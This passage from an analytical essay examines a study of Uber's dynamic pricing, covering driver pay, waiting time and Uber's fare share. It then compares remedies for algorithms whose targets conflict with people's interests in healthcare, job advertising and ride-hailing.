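The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and don't deduct what drivers spent on fuel, insurance and maintenance. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that time spent waiting for a request counts as work, but Uber pays only for driving to a passenger and for the trip itself. Pay fell by 14% if waiting time is counted but by only 3% if it isn't, so most of the fall came from longer waits. Dividing the first row by the second implies that drivers were paid for about 60% of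 their time on the app before the change and about 53% afterwards.

Uber can keep more of what passengers pay even if its average share per trip is unchanged, provided it takes a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose it takes 10% of one £10 fare, 20% of another and 45% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £21 of the £60 that passengers paid, or 35%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern. Uber's share rose with the fare and exceeded 50% on some trips, while on others Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The amount left for Uber per hour of driving rose by 38%. If those sums are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase is smaller, because prices rose sharply between the two periods. Uber also has to cover its other costs from this amount, so it isn't all profit.

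Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, average hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them earned less than before. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but that is inconsistent with the printed figures. The discrepancy may arise because the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation.

The study also reports that pay became harder to predict, but its evidence for this is mixed. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict pay in 2023. Yet a model trained on 2019 trips, from well before dynamic pricing, explained 83% of the variation in pay in 2024, almost as much as a model trained on 2023 trips. The failure may reflect something unusual in the 2022 records more than a permanent change in how Uber pays.

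Before the study appeared, press reports put Uber's share of fares as high as 47%. A spokesman said that the share was not that high when averaged over a week and that it had "remained stable for many years". The unchanged mean supports him, but Uber's income per hour of driving rose, so the mean is a poor guide to who gets the money. Uber also calculates its share differently, by subtracting passenger discounts and outside charges. In December 2024, it began telling drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

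Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The drivers volunteered, and people with grievances were probably more likely to do so. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and a surge of new drivers would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The evidence on Uber's share is stronger, because the new system directly causes that share to vary from trip to trip.

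### Matching the remedy to the conflict

| | What the system served | What people needed | Who pays for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care programme | Accurate forecasts of cost | Help with illness | Costlier but healthier patients, who lose places |
| Job advertisements | Bids and predicted engagement | News of suitable jobs | Advertisers, under Meta's design |
| Ride-hailing | Undisclosed, but Uber keeps the fare minus the driver's pay | Better and steadier pay | Uber or its passengers |

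The hospital is most like the lender whose examiners cared only about first loans, because a better training target could help both the organisation and the people it serves. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a failure of direct alignment. The remedy is to change the target, then test by experiment whether the people who score highest on it benefit most.

For job advertisements, a different label would be harder to find, because nobody records which users would have wanted a job they never saw. The platform also earns revenue from engagement, and neither the employer nor the job-seeker can see the skew, so the platform has little reason to correct it unprompted. A constraint on delivery suits this case, as long as it counts people instead of views, forbids cuts in total reach and covers large advertisements as well as small ones. Outsiders need to test the constraint with their own advertisements,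 because the official reviewer of Meta's system works from figures that Meta supplies. Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users switch off predictions of relevance for jobs, housing and credit.

Uber's case is closest to that of a lender that collects late fees. For a given trip and fare, every extra pound for the driver is a pound less for Uber, and better prediction can't change that. A fixed commission would at least give drivers a share of every fare increase, and it would be easy to check. But Uber could raise the percentage, as it did from 20% to 25%, so drivers would also need a legal limit or enough bargaining power to resist. Publishing the split for each trip would help drivers who have more than one offer choose between them.

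A rule that made Uber pay for waiting would address the largest part of the fall in hourly pay. An extra driver on the app shortens passengers' waits at almost no cost to Uber. If 100 drivers are logged in and there is work for 55 of them at any moment, at £36 an hour, the 100 drivers average £19.80 an hour. If Uber had to pay £12 for each hour of waiting, the 45 idle drivers would cost it £540 an hour, and it might admit only 70 drivers. Those 70 would average about £31 an hour, including waiting pay, but the other 30 would earn nothing from Uber, much as a cap on loan charges can shut out some borrowers.
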